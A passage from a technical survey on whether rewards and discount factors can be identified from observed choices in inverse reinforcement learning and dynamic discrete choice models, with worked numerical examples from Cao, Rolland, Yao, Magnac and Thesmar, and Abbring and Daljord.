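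Cao and colleagues tested the general method on a randomly generated problem with ten states, five actions and λ = 1. They gave a numerical optimiser the exact environment and the exact policy of a demonstrator with γ = 0.95, and had it search for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. The optimiser matched the policy almost perfectly from all six random starting points but never found the true reward. They then added the policy of a demonstrator with the same rewards and γ = 0.25. The optimiser again matched the policies from all six starting points, and this time also recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

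The two discount factors were favourable, though, because they were so far apart. A reward four periods away keeps 81 per cent of its weight at 0.95 but less than half of one per cent at 0.25. Few pairs of real people who want the same things are likely to differ that much.

### What a demonstrator cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues found that their condition held in all 100 random problems they generated, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held in a grid of 100 squares where a demonstrator moves up, down, left or right and sometimes slips to a neighbouring square. There they recovered the reward from two demonstrators with γ = 0.9 who slipped with different probabilities, and separately from two who slipped equally often but had different discount factors. Changing the environment is more practical for an assistant with a single principal because, as Rolland and colleagues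 point out, one person whose surroundings change while their rewards stay fixed can serve as two demonstrators.

Random problems make the method look more effective than it is, because in them every action affects everything. Real states usually include things that nobody in the model controls, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues proved that if some part of the state evolves independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, the full reward can't be recovered from any number of demonstrators. A person may love or hate sunny days, but if they can't affect the weather, that feeling adds the same amount to the value of every option and so doesn't change their choices. The monthly offers of meals and concerts were of this kind, since no booking affected them.

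Not knowing the full reward often does no harm. In a grid with wind that pushes the demonstrator one square in a random direction, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the full reward. But after they observed demonstrators under four different wind distributions, every reward function that fit the observations gave the right behaviour under any other wind distribution. They also proved that predictions carry over to a new environment exactly when observing a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

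Their other example is a model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest, while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it invests. The model has 400 states, so the matrix needs rank 799, but two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave only 552. The firm's behavior in those two environments was still enough to predict its investment in a third, far more volatile one. To recover the reward itself, Rolland and colleagues had to assume that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. They then recovered it exactly, including the constant that is usually left unknown. The assumption may be natural for a firm, but it is harder to say which quantities make up a person's rewards.

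### Choosing the environments

In all these results, the environments are given. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead lets the observer choose the environments and watch the same agent in each. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, and that the agent never makes a mistake. Without noise, there is no λ to set the reward's scale, so the observer can at best recover the reward up to scale and shift. They call this ambiguity *representational* and regard it as superficial. They call ambiguity that a further experiment could remove *experimental*.

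An observer with complete control over the environment can remove all experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. Each round pairs up the remaining states and lets the agent either stay where it is for good or switch to the other state in the pair. One experiment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. The procedure then measures every other state against those two by offering the agent a gamble. The agent can stay in the state for certain, or accept a probability p of going to the worst state for good and otherwise go to the best state for good. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for p finds the point of indifference, again for all states at once. With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the procedure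 takes about 21 experiments, seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

Although Amin and Singh count γ as a known part of the environment, this procedure never uses it. Every comparison is between constant streams of reward that begin at the same moment, so the discount factor multiplies both sides equally and cancels. The agent's answers therefore contain no information about γ. After finishing the procedure, an experimenter could measure γ by offering the agent a choice between a middling state soon and the best state later, but Amin and Singh do not do this.

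An experimenter with less control does need to know γ. Suppose that an agent in a maze walks four steps to square y rather than eleven steps to square x, and that the squares on the way are worth nothing. Then y must be worth at least 21 per cent as much as x (0.8⁷) if γ = 0.8, and at least 70 per cent as much (0.95⁷) if γ = 0.95.

Amin and Singh tested this restricted setting on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They set γ to 0.8, and the observer could only add or remove walls. The best single-maze method misjudged at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen at random, the largest error was 0.97. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27.

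Later work has mostly tried to use demonstrations efficiently. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the learner choose informative environments, whereas the learner in Cao and colleagues' and Rolland and colleagues' work observes passively. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), the learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the one whose demonstrations would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The loss from acting on the learned reward is guaranteed to fall roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, and in their experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Their tasks have a fixed length and no discount factor.

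A second environment is still needed when other kinds of evidence are available. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with corrections, emergency stops and judgements about which of two courses of action is better. With unlimited data, the judgements narrowed the possible rewards most, but even unlimited feedback in a single environment left some ambiguity about the reward.

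### Nearly dependent equations

A pair of demonstrators can pass the rank test and still be useless in practice. In the village example, suppose the observer sees the impatient person stay in the city in 62 per cent of years instead of 59. The 0.487 in the second equation becomes 0.547, and the inferred cost of leaving the village is 0.93 instead of 1, which is tolerable. If the less patient person had γ = 0.85 instead of 0.5, the same error of 0.06 would reduce the inferred cost to 0.08. The error in the cost would be larger because solving for d₁ involves dividing by γ₁ − γ₂, which would be 0.05 instead of 0.4.

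Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the equations. Singular values measure how strongly the equations respond to different changes in the unknowns, and the smallest is always zero because of the constant. A large ratio means that small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward. The environment is usually an estimate too. Rolland and colleagues show how large the second-smallest singular value must be, given the error in the transition probabilities, before the observer can trust that the true environments pass the test.

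Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example in which the exact opposite of the true reward function fits almost perfectly. The example has two states, two actions and two environments, both with γ = 0.9, and the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in one state slightly changes the probability of the next state. The rank condition holds however small this change is.

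If it is 0.01, the demonstrator chooses that action 49.8 per cent of the time. A demonstrator with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2 per cent of the time, and an observer would need about 50,000 visits to that state for the difference to reach twice the sampling error. With fewer visits, the observer could easily infer the opposite reward, and an assistant that acted on it in an environment where actions mattered would steer towards the wrong state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of the angle between the two environments' sets of invisible changes. The wider the angle, the more error in the records the observer can tolerate. With only one demonstrator, they can guarantee good results only for small changes to the environment.

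### The discount factors must come from elsewhere

Better data would solve that problem but would not remove the dependence on γ. The equations of Cao and colleagues, and the rank condition built on them, require known values of γ₁ and γ₂. It is hard to see how an observer could learn two people's discount factors exactly without knowing anything about what they want.

A wrong discount factor can still fit the data exactly. Suppose the observer in the village example believes the impatient person has γ = 0.6 instead of 0.5. The equations still have a solution, and the resulting reward function reproduces all four percentages in the table. Under that reward function, leaving the village lowers the reward by 0.61 and leaving the city lowers it by 1.39, when the true figure is 1 for both. Any other pair of different discount factors above zero also fits exactly, because the one spare equation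 in this example does not involve γ. Larger problems have spare equations that do involve γ and can rule out some pairs, so an observer who is sure that two people share a reward can learn about their discount factors.

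## Several people with one reward and unknown discount factors

Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues could recover a shared reward because they assumed they knew everyone's discount factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), Yao, Pan and colleagues (a different Yao from the one who studied mobile-phone users) drop that assumption and try to learn the reward and the discount factors together. One of their examples is an intensive care unit where some teams take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. They interpret the quicker teams as having the same goals as the other teams but a smaller discount factor, because the quicker teams give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

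### Testing a guess

In their model, K demonstrators act in the same environment T with the same noise scale λ. The reward r(s) depends only on the state, and a demonstrator receives it on arriving there. Demonstrator k has a discount factor γₖ, which the observer does not know, and a value function vₖ. For every state s and action a, the soft-optimal choice rule gives

λ log πₖ(a|s) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [r(s′) + γₖ vₖ(s′)] − vₖ(s)

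The equations are difficult because the term γₖvₖ multiplies two unknowns. But if the observer guesses all K discount factors, the equations become linear in the reward and the value functions, and a computer can check whether they have a solution.

Yao and colleagues' Proposition 2 describes the possible outcomes of guessing the discount factors. If the equations contradict each other, no shared reward reproduces everyone's behaviour at those discount factors, and the observer can reject the guess. If the equations are consistent and have rank K|S| + |S| − 1, exactly one reward function fits, up to an added constant. The proof follows Rolland and colleagues, who could assume that a solution exists because their discount factors were correct. With guessed discount factors, a solution may not exist, and if one does, it may not be the true reward.

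The two friends in the waiting example show how a wrong guess can survive. Their log odds of waiting gave two equations for the later reward x and for c, the immediate gain or loss from waiting. With the discount factors unknown, these become

c + γ₁²x = 0.62

c + γ₂²x = −0.50

The true values were γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.5, x = 2 and c = −1. But discount factors of 0.8 and 0.52 fit just as well, with x = 3 and c = −1.3. The observer cannot even tell which friend is more patient. If we swap the discount factors, so that the friend who waits more often has γ = 0.5, the equations give x = −2 and c = 1.12. Both friends would then enjoy waiting and dislike what follows, and the less patient one would wait more because they give less weight to the unpleasant outcome.

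### Why counting equations is not enough

Each additional demonstrator adds |S||A| equations but only |S| + 1 unknowns (a value for each state and a discount factor). With ten states and four actions, that is 40 equations for 11 unknowns. Yao and colleagues argue from this count that fewer guesses at the discount factors should fit as the number of demonstrators grows.

The count alone proves nothing, because some equations may repeat what others already imply. With ten states and four actions, one person's record gives 40 equations for 21 unknowns (ten rewards, ten values and γ), yet it fits every discount factor. If r*, γ* and V are the person's true reward function, discount factor and value function, then at any other γ the reward

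r*(s) + (γ* − γ) V(s)

leads to the same choices. Yao and colleagues use this construction in one of their proofs. It is the same offsetting change to the reward as before, which here depends only on the state because the reward comes on arrival. Restricting the reward to states therefore does not identify a single person's discount factor.

The same formula shows when a second person helps. Suppose that the environment passes the earlier test for two discount factors, which means that the actions lead to sufficiently varied places. Then, at any given γ, the formula gives the only state reward that fits the person's record, apart from a constant. Two people can share a reward at the guesses γ₁ and γ₂ only if

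(γ₁* − γ₁) V₁(s) − (γ₂* − γ₂) V₂(s)

is the same number in every state. Correct guesses make it zero everywhere. Wrong guesses can work only if plotting V₁ against V₂, with one point for each state, gives a straight line. With two states it always does, but with many states it would be a coincidence. In a varied environment, then, two people who share a state reward are normally enough to identify both discount factors.

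This no longer holds if the reward can also depend on the action, for example when moving house is unpleasant in itself. When two people act in the same environment, their value functions enter Cao and colleagues' equation only through the combinations v₁ − v₂ and γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂. For any two different guesses of the discount factors, we can choose v₁ and v₂ so that both combinations keep their true values, so every such pair fits, however many states and actions there are. To rule out any such pair, the observer needs a second environment, a restriction on the reward or a third person. A third person adds two more combinations to match but only one more value function to adjust, so wrong guesses will usually not fit if the environment is varied enough.

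In the waiting example, adding more friends never reduces the uncertainty about x and c, because each new friend adds one equation, for their log odds of waiting, and one unknown, their discount factor.

### Searching for the discount factors

Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms, one for demonstrators who never make mistakes and one for soft-optimal demonstrators. In both, an outer loop proposes a discount factor for each person, and an inner step looks for a shared reward given those discount factors. The outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier proposals and uses the model's predictions to choose the next one.

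The first algorithm extends Ng and Russell's linear-programming method. Many rewards make one demonstrator's recorded actions optimal at a known γ. Ng and Russell's method chooses among them by maximizing the total margin by which the recorded actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards.

The obvious way to extend the method to several people is to add up their margins and search over their discount factors too. Yao and colleagues found that this can assign the same discount factor to people who behave differently. In one test with three demonstrators, it returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. Two people with the same reward and discount factor can make different choices without error only if the options are tied, so the method had fitted a real difference in behaviour as a tie.

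Their version avoids this by first solving a separate linear program to find the states where a shared reward can make each person's recorded action strictly better than the alternatives. It then chooses the reward that maximizes the smallest of those margins. A guess fails if it leaves two people's policies tied everywhere.

The second algorithm builds on maximum causal entropy. When γ is known, this method finds the most random policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator does, with later visits discounted. Choosing the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable is easier to compute and gives the same answer, an agreement between two optimisation problems called *strong duality*.

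Yao and colleagues proved that strong duality between maximising entropy and maximising likelihood fails when the discount factors are unknown. For the same behaviour, total discounted entropy increases with γ, because later randomness counts for more. The likelihood score sums the log probabilities of the choices, with the term at time t multiplied by γᵗ. These terms are negative, so a lower γ improves the score by shrinking the later ones. Maximising this score over rewards and discount factors together may therefore give an answer that does not reproduce the recorded behaviour.

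To get around this, the second algorithm guesses the discount factors in an outer loop and keeps them fixed during the inner step, where the easier method still works. It then checks whether the resulting policies match the recorded visits closely enough. If they do not, it gives the guess a negative score and the outer loop tries another.

### Three demonstrators in three small worlds

Yao and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated domains, each with three demonstrators. In the "big-small" domain, the demonstrator walks across a grid to either a nearby reward of 2 or a distant one of 20, and each step subtracts 2 from the total. In the cliff domain, the demonstrator can try to reach a reward of 20 by risking a fall off a cliff, which loses 10.

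The toy domain has four states. From the starting state, the demonstrator can go straight to the final state, worth 10, with a 95 per cent chance of success, or first try to reach one of two intermediate states. One is worth 6 and can be reached with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the other is worth 7, with a 60 per cent chance. If a move fails, the demonstrator stays put and tries again. Both intermediate states lead to the final state whatever the demonstrator does.

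They then tested every combination of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, about a million for three people. In all three domains, only the true combination had a reward that reproduced everyone's behaviour.

With two demonstrators in the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors fitted the demonstrated behaviour, each with its own reward function. Yao and colleagues tested these reward functions in 100 variations of the problem with random discount factors and chances of success. About 40 per cent of the reward functions would lead a person who acted on them to lose more than half of the value available under the true reward.

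The result for three demonstrators is less conclusive in the toy domain than in the other two. In a grid world, a walker can try to move in four directions from almost every square, so the environment is varied enough for the earlier argument to apply. In the toy domain, only the starting state offers a real choice. Three people choosing among three options give us six log odds for seven unknowns (four rewards and three discount factors), so we should expect a curve of wrong answers to fit the log odds perfectly.

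We can calculate that curve. Suppose that λ is 1, the starting state is worth 0 and the episode ends at the final state. Three demonstrators with the discount factors that Yao and colleagues used, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, then favour three different routes: the first goes straight to the final state on 67 per cent of attempts, the second tries the state worth 6 on 62 per cent and the third tries the state worth 7 on 66 per cent. Discount factors of about 0.17, 0.39 and 0.88 reproduce all these choices exactly, with quite different rewards:

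| State | True reward | Reward at the wrong discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 16.6 |
| First intermediate state | 6 | 5.7 |
| Second intermediate state | 7 | −1.8 |
| Final state | 10 | 9.0 |

The combinations that fit form a straight line from (0, 0.25, 0.80) up to but not including (0.40, 0.58, 1). Only the true combination consists of exact hundredths, so a search in steps of 0.01 would find only that one. But the first person's discount factor could be anything from 0 to just under 0.40, as long as the other two change with it.

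Rawat and Rust give the result without these qualifications. In a footnote to their survey, they write that Yao and colleagues show that observing experts with different planning horizons "identifies both rewards and discount factors". Yao and colleagues proved only how to tell whether a given guess at the discount factors fits and when it leaves only one reward. In three particular problems, they also found by grid search that no wrong guess on the grid fitted. Their own wording is partly responsible for the confusion, because they conclude in their introduction that rewards and discount factors are both identifiable "in many applications". Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt were more careful in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, where they called the account of identifiability "empirical".

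### Right order, wrong values

On the toy domain, the linear-programming method needed fewer than 100 guesses and the entropy method fewer than 50. In all three domains, both methods ranked the demonstrators correctly by patience but often got their discount factors wrong.

For the linear-programming method, each demonstrator has a range of correct discount factors, because a person who never makes mistakes behaves identically across that range. In the big-small domain, the least patient demonstrator's behaviour was optimal for any γ up to 0.2, and the next one's for any γ between 0.2 and 0.68. The method's estimates were 0.38 and 0.74, both outside the correct ranges. The method selects the discount factors that allow the widest margins, and nothing about this criterion favours the true values.

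In the toy domain, the entropy method estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, where the single true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. It was closer in the cliff domain, with estimates of 0, 0.31 and 0.55 for true values of 0, 0.2 and 0.52. None of its nine estimates across the three domains was too low, probably because the algorithm accepts approximate matches to the recorded behaviour and its entropy objective favours those with higher discount factors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance admits more solutions than their theory allows.

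These errors matter to anyone who wants to know how patient a person is. A reward five periods away keeps 3 per cent of its weight at a discount factor of 0.5 but 37 per cent at 0.82.

The learned rewards did much better when Yao and colleagues tested them in new versions of each problem. Those from the linear-programming method lost at most 4 per cent of the available value on average, and in the cliff domain neither method lost anything. The entropy method was the exception in the toy domain, where it lost 21 per cent because it misjudged the reward of the starting state, which is also the reward that changes most in the table above.

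Good performance is weak evidence that a discount factor is correct. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that planning over a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results in less time. A researcher who picks the discount factor that works best may therefore choose one that suits the algorithm and the amount of data rather than the person's own discount factor.

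### People who want different things

The methods of Yao and colleagues depend on everyone having the same reward function. If people want different things, the observer may mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience.

Suppose that the second friend in the waiting example also has γ = 0.9, but values the later reward at 1 instead of 2. This friend waits 45 per cent of the time. An observer who believes that both friends value the later reward at 2, and who correctly takes c to be −1, will infer a discount factor of 0.64 for the second friend. Differences in noise cause the same kind of mistake. If the second friend had the same rewards and discount factor as the first but twice the noise scale, the observer would infer 0.81.

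The intensive care example has this problem too. A team that takes patients off the ventilator early may care less about the distant future, or it may worry more about the complications of long ventilation, and either could lead to the same decisions.

If people do not share a reward, an observer can sometimes detect this because no combination of discount factors fits all their records. But a poor fit does not show which assumption is wrong, since it could also arise because the noise scales differ or because one person does not discount exponentially. Records are finite, so the estimated policies will almost never satisfy the equations exactly, even if the reward is shared. The observer therefore has to allow some error, and can then mistake a small difference in taste for a difference in patience.

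The assumption that people share a reward is more plausible when someone else sets the goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied people who crossed a simulated road or overtook cars in a driving game, where everyone scored points by the same rules. Their model explains the choices with a set of policies that sum the same reward over different numbers of future steps. In the road-crossing game, it predicted 65 per cent of actions in unseen episodes, compared with 55 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

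Even there, players may care about things other than points. Kim and colleagues found that one measure of planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety. Anxious people may plan differently, but they may also mind collisions more than the lost points warrant, and fitting the same reward to everyone could make this look like a difference in planning depth.

An assistant's principals do not share a reward function. Yao and colleagues describe the shared reward as a first step and leave the case where both rewards and horizons vary to future work. If each person can have any reward function, the formula r*(s) + (γ* − γ)V(s) applies to each person separately. The observer can pick any discount factor for each person and find rewards that reproduce everyone's behaviour exactly, so other people's records don't help the observer identify any one person's discount factor.

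## Changing future payoffs while present payoffs stay fixed

Further offers to the same person can reveal their discount factor where other people's records cannot. In the waiting example, let c again be the immediate reward of waiting minus that of taking the early reward, and let x be the worth of the later reward. At a delay of d periods, the log odds of waiting are c + γᵈx. Suppose that the observer knows neither c nor x, but sees how often the person waits at three different delays:

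| Delay in periods | Waits | Log odds of waiting | Drop from the previous delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.800 | |
| 2 | 65% | 0.620 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.458 | 0.162 |

Dividing 0.162 by 0.180 gives 0.9, the person's discount factor. The drops are γ(1 − γ)x and γ²(1 − γ)x; c cancels from both because it is the same at every delay. Dividing the second drop by the first cancels x and leaves γ. The noise scale λ also cancels, because it divides all the log odds equally. Once γ is known, the observer can recover x = 2 and c = −1, in units of λ.

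In the two friends' records, the pleasure of anticipation could not be separated from the later reward. Here, it does not affect the estimate of γ if it adds the same amount m in every period between the choice and the reward. The drops become γ[(1 − γ)x − m] and γ²[(1 − γ)x − m], and their ratio is still γ.

The method does need the later reward to be worth x whatever the delay. If its worth can change with the delay, a person with γ = 0.5 fits the table just as well if they value the reward at 3.60 after one period, 6.48 after two and 11.66 after three. Each value is 1.8 times the one before, and 1.8 × 0.5 is 0.9. Adding a fourth or fifth delay would not distinguish this person from one with γ = 0.9, because the ratio of the drops measures only the product of γ and the reward's growth per period. For example, if the biggest bands put their concerts on sale furthest ahead, an observer who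 compares bookings at different delays will overestimate the person's patience.

The method also needs a lot of data when the delays are close together. Rounding the log odds to match the whole percentages in the table moves the estimate from 0.9 to 0.95. For a standard error of 0.1, the observer would need about 74,000 choices at each delay. With delays of one, six and eleven periods, about 270 choices at each would be enough, because the drops are much larger.

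### Exclusion restrictions

Economists use the term *exclusion restriction* for the assumption that some change alters a person's future prospects but not their immediate reward. Formally, an action a brings the same reward in two states s₁ and s₂, so r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a), but leads to a different future in each. In the waiting example, the two states are offers with different delays.

Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) give the usual intuition in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey of how economists model competing firms. People who do not respond to a change that affects only the future are short-sighted, and the more strongly people respond, the more they care about the future.

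This intuition can fail. Suppose the observer knows that x is 2 but has seen only the delays of one and two periods. The drop of 0.18 must equal 2γ(1 − γ), which is true at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The extra period matters little to a patient person because the reward keeps most of its value, falling from 1.8 to 1.62, and little to a very impatient person because the reward was already worth almost nothing, falling from 0.2 to 0.02. The delay of three periods separates the two, since the log odds would be 0.458 for the patient person and 0.602 for the impatient one.

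### Magnac and Thesmar's restriction

An early result by Magnac and Thesmar seemed to avoid this ambiguity. They proved that one exclusion restriction can give a single discount factor, but the restriction applies to a less familiar quantity than the reward.

To see what it is, set λ to 1, choose a reference action a₀ and define m(s) = −log π(a₀|s). The choice rule implies that V(s) = Q(s,a₀) + m(s), so m(s) is what the person would lose if someone forced them to take a₀ this period. It is close to zero in states where they nearly always take a₀ anyway. The observer can calculate it directly from the record. Substituting for V in the log odds gives

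log [π(a|s) / π(a₀|s)] = U(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] m(s′)

where

U(s,a) = r(s,a) − r(s,a₀) + γ Σₛ′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] Q(s′,a₀)

Magnac and Thesmar call U the *current value*. It compares taking a now and a₀ next period with taking a₀ in both periods, with the best actions following in either case. Their Proposition 4 assumes that U(s₁,a) = U(s₂,a) for some known pair of states. Subtracting the equation for s₂ from the equation for s₁ then removes U. In the remaining equation, the only unknown is γ, which is multiplied by a number the observer can calculate, so there is only one solution unless that number is zero.

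The current value, despite its name, depends on the future through Q(s′,a₀). Abbring and Daljord object that the two plans rarely match anything people consider, and that most natural changes to a person's prospects would also change U. They also found that applied researchers often misread the proposition. For example, a 2016 study of where people choose to live cited it as showing that a variable is enough if it "shifts expectations but not current utility".

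### A restriction on the reward itself

Abbring and Daljord worked out what follows from the assumption that researchers actually want to make, r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a). They set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state, though any constant would do. Then Q(s,a₀) is just γ times the expected value of the next state, and

V(s) = m(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

The observer knows m and T, so this equation gives V in every state for any guess at γ. The log odds of a against a₀ are r(s,a) plus γ times the difference that a makes to expected future value. Subtracting one state from the other removes the reward and leaves a single equation in γ:

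log [π(a|s₁) / π(a₀|s₁)] − log [π(a|s₂) / π(a₀|s₂)] = γ Σₛ′ D(s′) V(s′)

where D(s′) = T(s′|s₁,a) − T(s′|s₁,a₀) − T(s′|s₂,a) + T(s′|s₂,a₀).

The left-hand side is the person's response to the change of state. The right-hand side is how much they care about the next period, multiplied by how much is at stake in it. The stakes depend on the guess at γ because V does. Someone who cares little about the next period can therefore respond in the same way as someone who cares a lot about it, if the stakes are larger for the first person.

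The solutions cannot form a continuous range, though. Solving for V turns the right-hand side into a power series in γ, and a nonconstant power series cannot take the same value at points that accumulate inside its interval of convergence. Abbring and Daljord use this fact to prove that every solution is isolated and that only finitely many lie below any bound less than 1. Their theorem requires either that the person responds to the change or that Σₛ′ D(s′)m(s′) is not zero, which rules out changes that make no difference at any γ. The latest version of *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that the number of solutions is at most the number of states minus one.

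Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states that reaches this limit. The person chooses between an action A and the reference action, and A brings the same immediate reward in states 1 and 2:

| State | Chooses A | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after A | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after the reference action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 |
| 2 | 49% | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |
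| 3 | 10% | not needed | 0, 1, 0 |

The log odds of A are 0.04 higher in state 1 than in state 2. As γ rises from 0, the predicted difference climbs to about 0.07 near γ = 0.75 and then falls, so it equals 0.04 at both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95. The stakes are about 0.12 at γ = 0.34 and about 0.04 at γ = 0.95. In states 1 and 2, A brings 0.08 more reward than the reference action if γ is 0.34, and 0.28 more if γ is 0.95. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction would give a single discount factor, γ = 0.31, which matches neither value.

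The example is also very sensitive to small changes in how often the person chooses each action. If the person chose A in 48 per cent of visits to state 2 instead of 49, the difference would be 0.08 and no discount factor would fit. Under Magnac and Thesmar's restriction, the same change would move the inferred discount factor from 0.31 to 0.72.

When no discount factor fits, the observer learns that some assumption is wrong, which the record could never show without restrictions. But Abbring and Daljord point out that a false restriction may also fit perfectly and give the wrong γ, as when the observer assumes x is constant for the person whose later reward grew with the delay. Only outside knowledge of the person can then reveal the mistake.

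### Choosing between the solutions

A second exclusion restriction usually helps, because the true discount factor must satisfy both equations and a wrong one is unlikely to. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Present bias adds a second discount parameter, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives two restrictions as the minimum in that case.

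Errors in choice probabilities estimated from real data can make the discount factor harder to identify. Abbring and Daljord added errors too small to change the probabilities at two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no discount factor satisfied both. If anything, the results now seemed to point to a low discount factor, although the true one was 0.90. Abbring and Daljord therefore recommend reporting every value that comes close to satisfying both equations. With the tolerance they chose for illustration, those values run from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

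Restricting the person's choices can also separate the solutions. Schneider's *Identification of Time Preferences* shows that outside variation in the chance of a restriction identifies the discount factor directly, without fixing the reward of any action. The formula for the current value suggests why. Suppose the person learns that they may have to take the reference action next period, but not after that. This leaves U unchanged, and if the restriction applies in state s′, the person loses m(s′), which the observer already knows. In the three-state example, a 50 per cent chance of this restriction would make A more attractive in state 1, because A often leads to state 3, where the person usually takes the reference action anyway. The share choosing A would rise from 50 to 51 per cent if γ is 0.34, and to 53 per cent if it is 0.95.

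### Why stopping problems give a single answer

In some decision problems, one exclusion restriction is enough to identify the discount factor. Suppose someone decides each month whether to keep or cancel a gym membership, and cancelling is final and has a payoff of zero. They cancel in 40 per cent of ordinary months and 20 per cent of discounted months. Very occasionally, the gym announces a discount for the following month. The announcement changes nothing about the gym this month, so the exclusion restriction is plausible.

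Because cancelling is worth zero, the value of being a member is −log of the probability of cancelling. That is 0.92 in an ordinary month and 1.61 in a discounted one, so the announcement raises next month's value by 0.69. The person stays in 60 per cent of ordinary months. If they stay in 68 per cent of months with an announcement, their log odds of staying rise by 0.35, so the discount factor γ is 0.35/0.69, or about 0.5. If they stayed in 74 per cent of those months, γ would be 0.92. The solution is unique because the observer can calculate the change in next month's value without knowing γ.

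The general property behind this is *finite dependence*. It holds when today's choice stops affecting the state after the person has taken the reference action for some fixed number of periods, ρ. Abbring and Daljord prove that the power series then ends after ρ terms, which leaves at most ρ solutions, and only one when ρ is 1.

A well-known case is Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so a replacement next month erases the effect of this month's choice, and ρ is 1. This favours identification, but Abbring and Daljord doubt the exclusion restriction, which would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages.

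Aguirregabiria and colleagues write that two discount factors remain possible in models where firms enter and leave a market. But only one is possible in Abbring and Daljord's version, where leaving costs nothing, because a single period out of the market erases the effect of the earlier choice. If entering also costs nothing, firms can ignore the future, and γ cannot be identified from their choices.

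Finite dependence is sufficient but not necessary. Abbring and Daljord also describe women who choose each period whether to work, partly to gain experience that pays off later. Work is equally unpleasant for novices and for those with some experience, but the more experienced group is closer to the higher wage and has skills to lose by staying at home. As a result, 44 per cent of novices work, compared with 56 per cent of the more experienced group. The predicted gap between the groups always grows with γ, so only the true value, 0.80, fits the observed gap. A known final date can also identify γ.

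### Changing the environment without restricting rewards

An assistant may see its principal's environment change in many ways at once, with no two states that clearly share a reward. If the reward function and γ stay the same, the principal's behavior in two environments still provides 2|S|(|A| − 1) free choice probabilities. The unknowns are γ and the |S||A| rewards, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the principal's choices, so only |S||A| unknowns need to be determined. With ten states and four actions, the assistant has 60 probabilities for 40 unknowns. The two counts are equal when there are only two actions.

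This count is suggestive but not a proof. Some of the probabilities may be redundant, as with several demonstrators, and the earlier results for two environments assume that γ is known.

Having as many observed percentages as unknowns does not guarantee that the discount factor can be identified, as the village example shows. The person with γ = 0.9 chooses to stay in 92 per cent of years in the village and 40 per cent of years in the city. Suppose half of all attempted moves start to fail, but a failed attempt gives the same immediate payoff as a successful one. The percentages become 90 and 44. There are now four percentages and four unknowns, but every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 fits all four percentages. For example, γ = 0.5 fits if staying in the city is worth 0, staying in the village 1.31, leaving the village −0.64 and leaving the city −0.05. The fourth percentage adds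 no information because the log odds of staying in the village fall by exactly as much as the log odds of staying in the city rise.

If the observer also knows that the penalty for moving is the same in both directions, only γ = 0.9 fits. At γ = 0.5, the penalty would have to be 1.95 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

### Restrictions from economic theory

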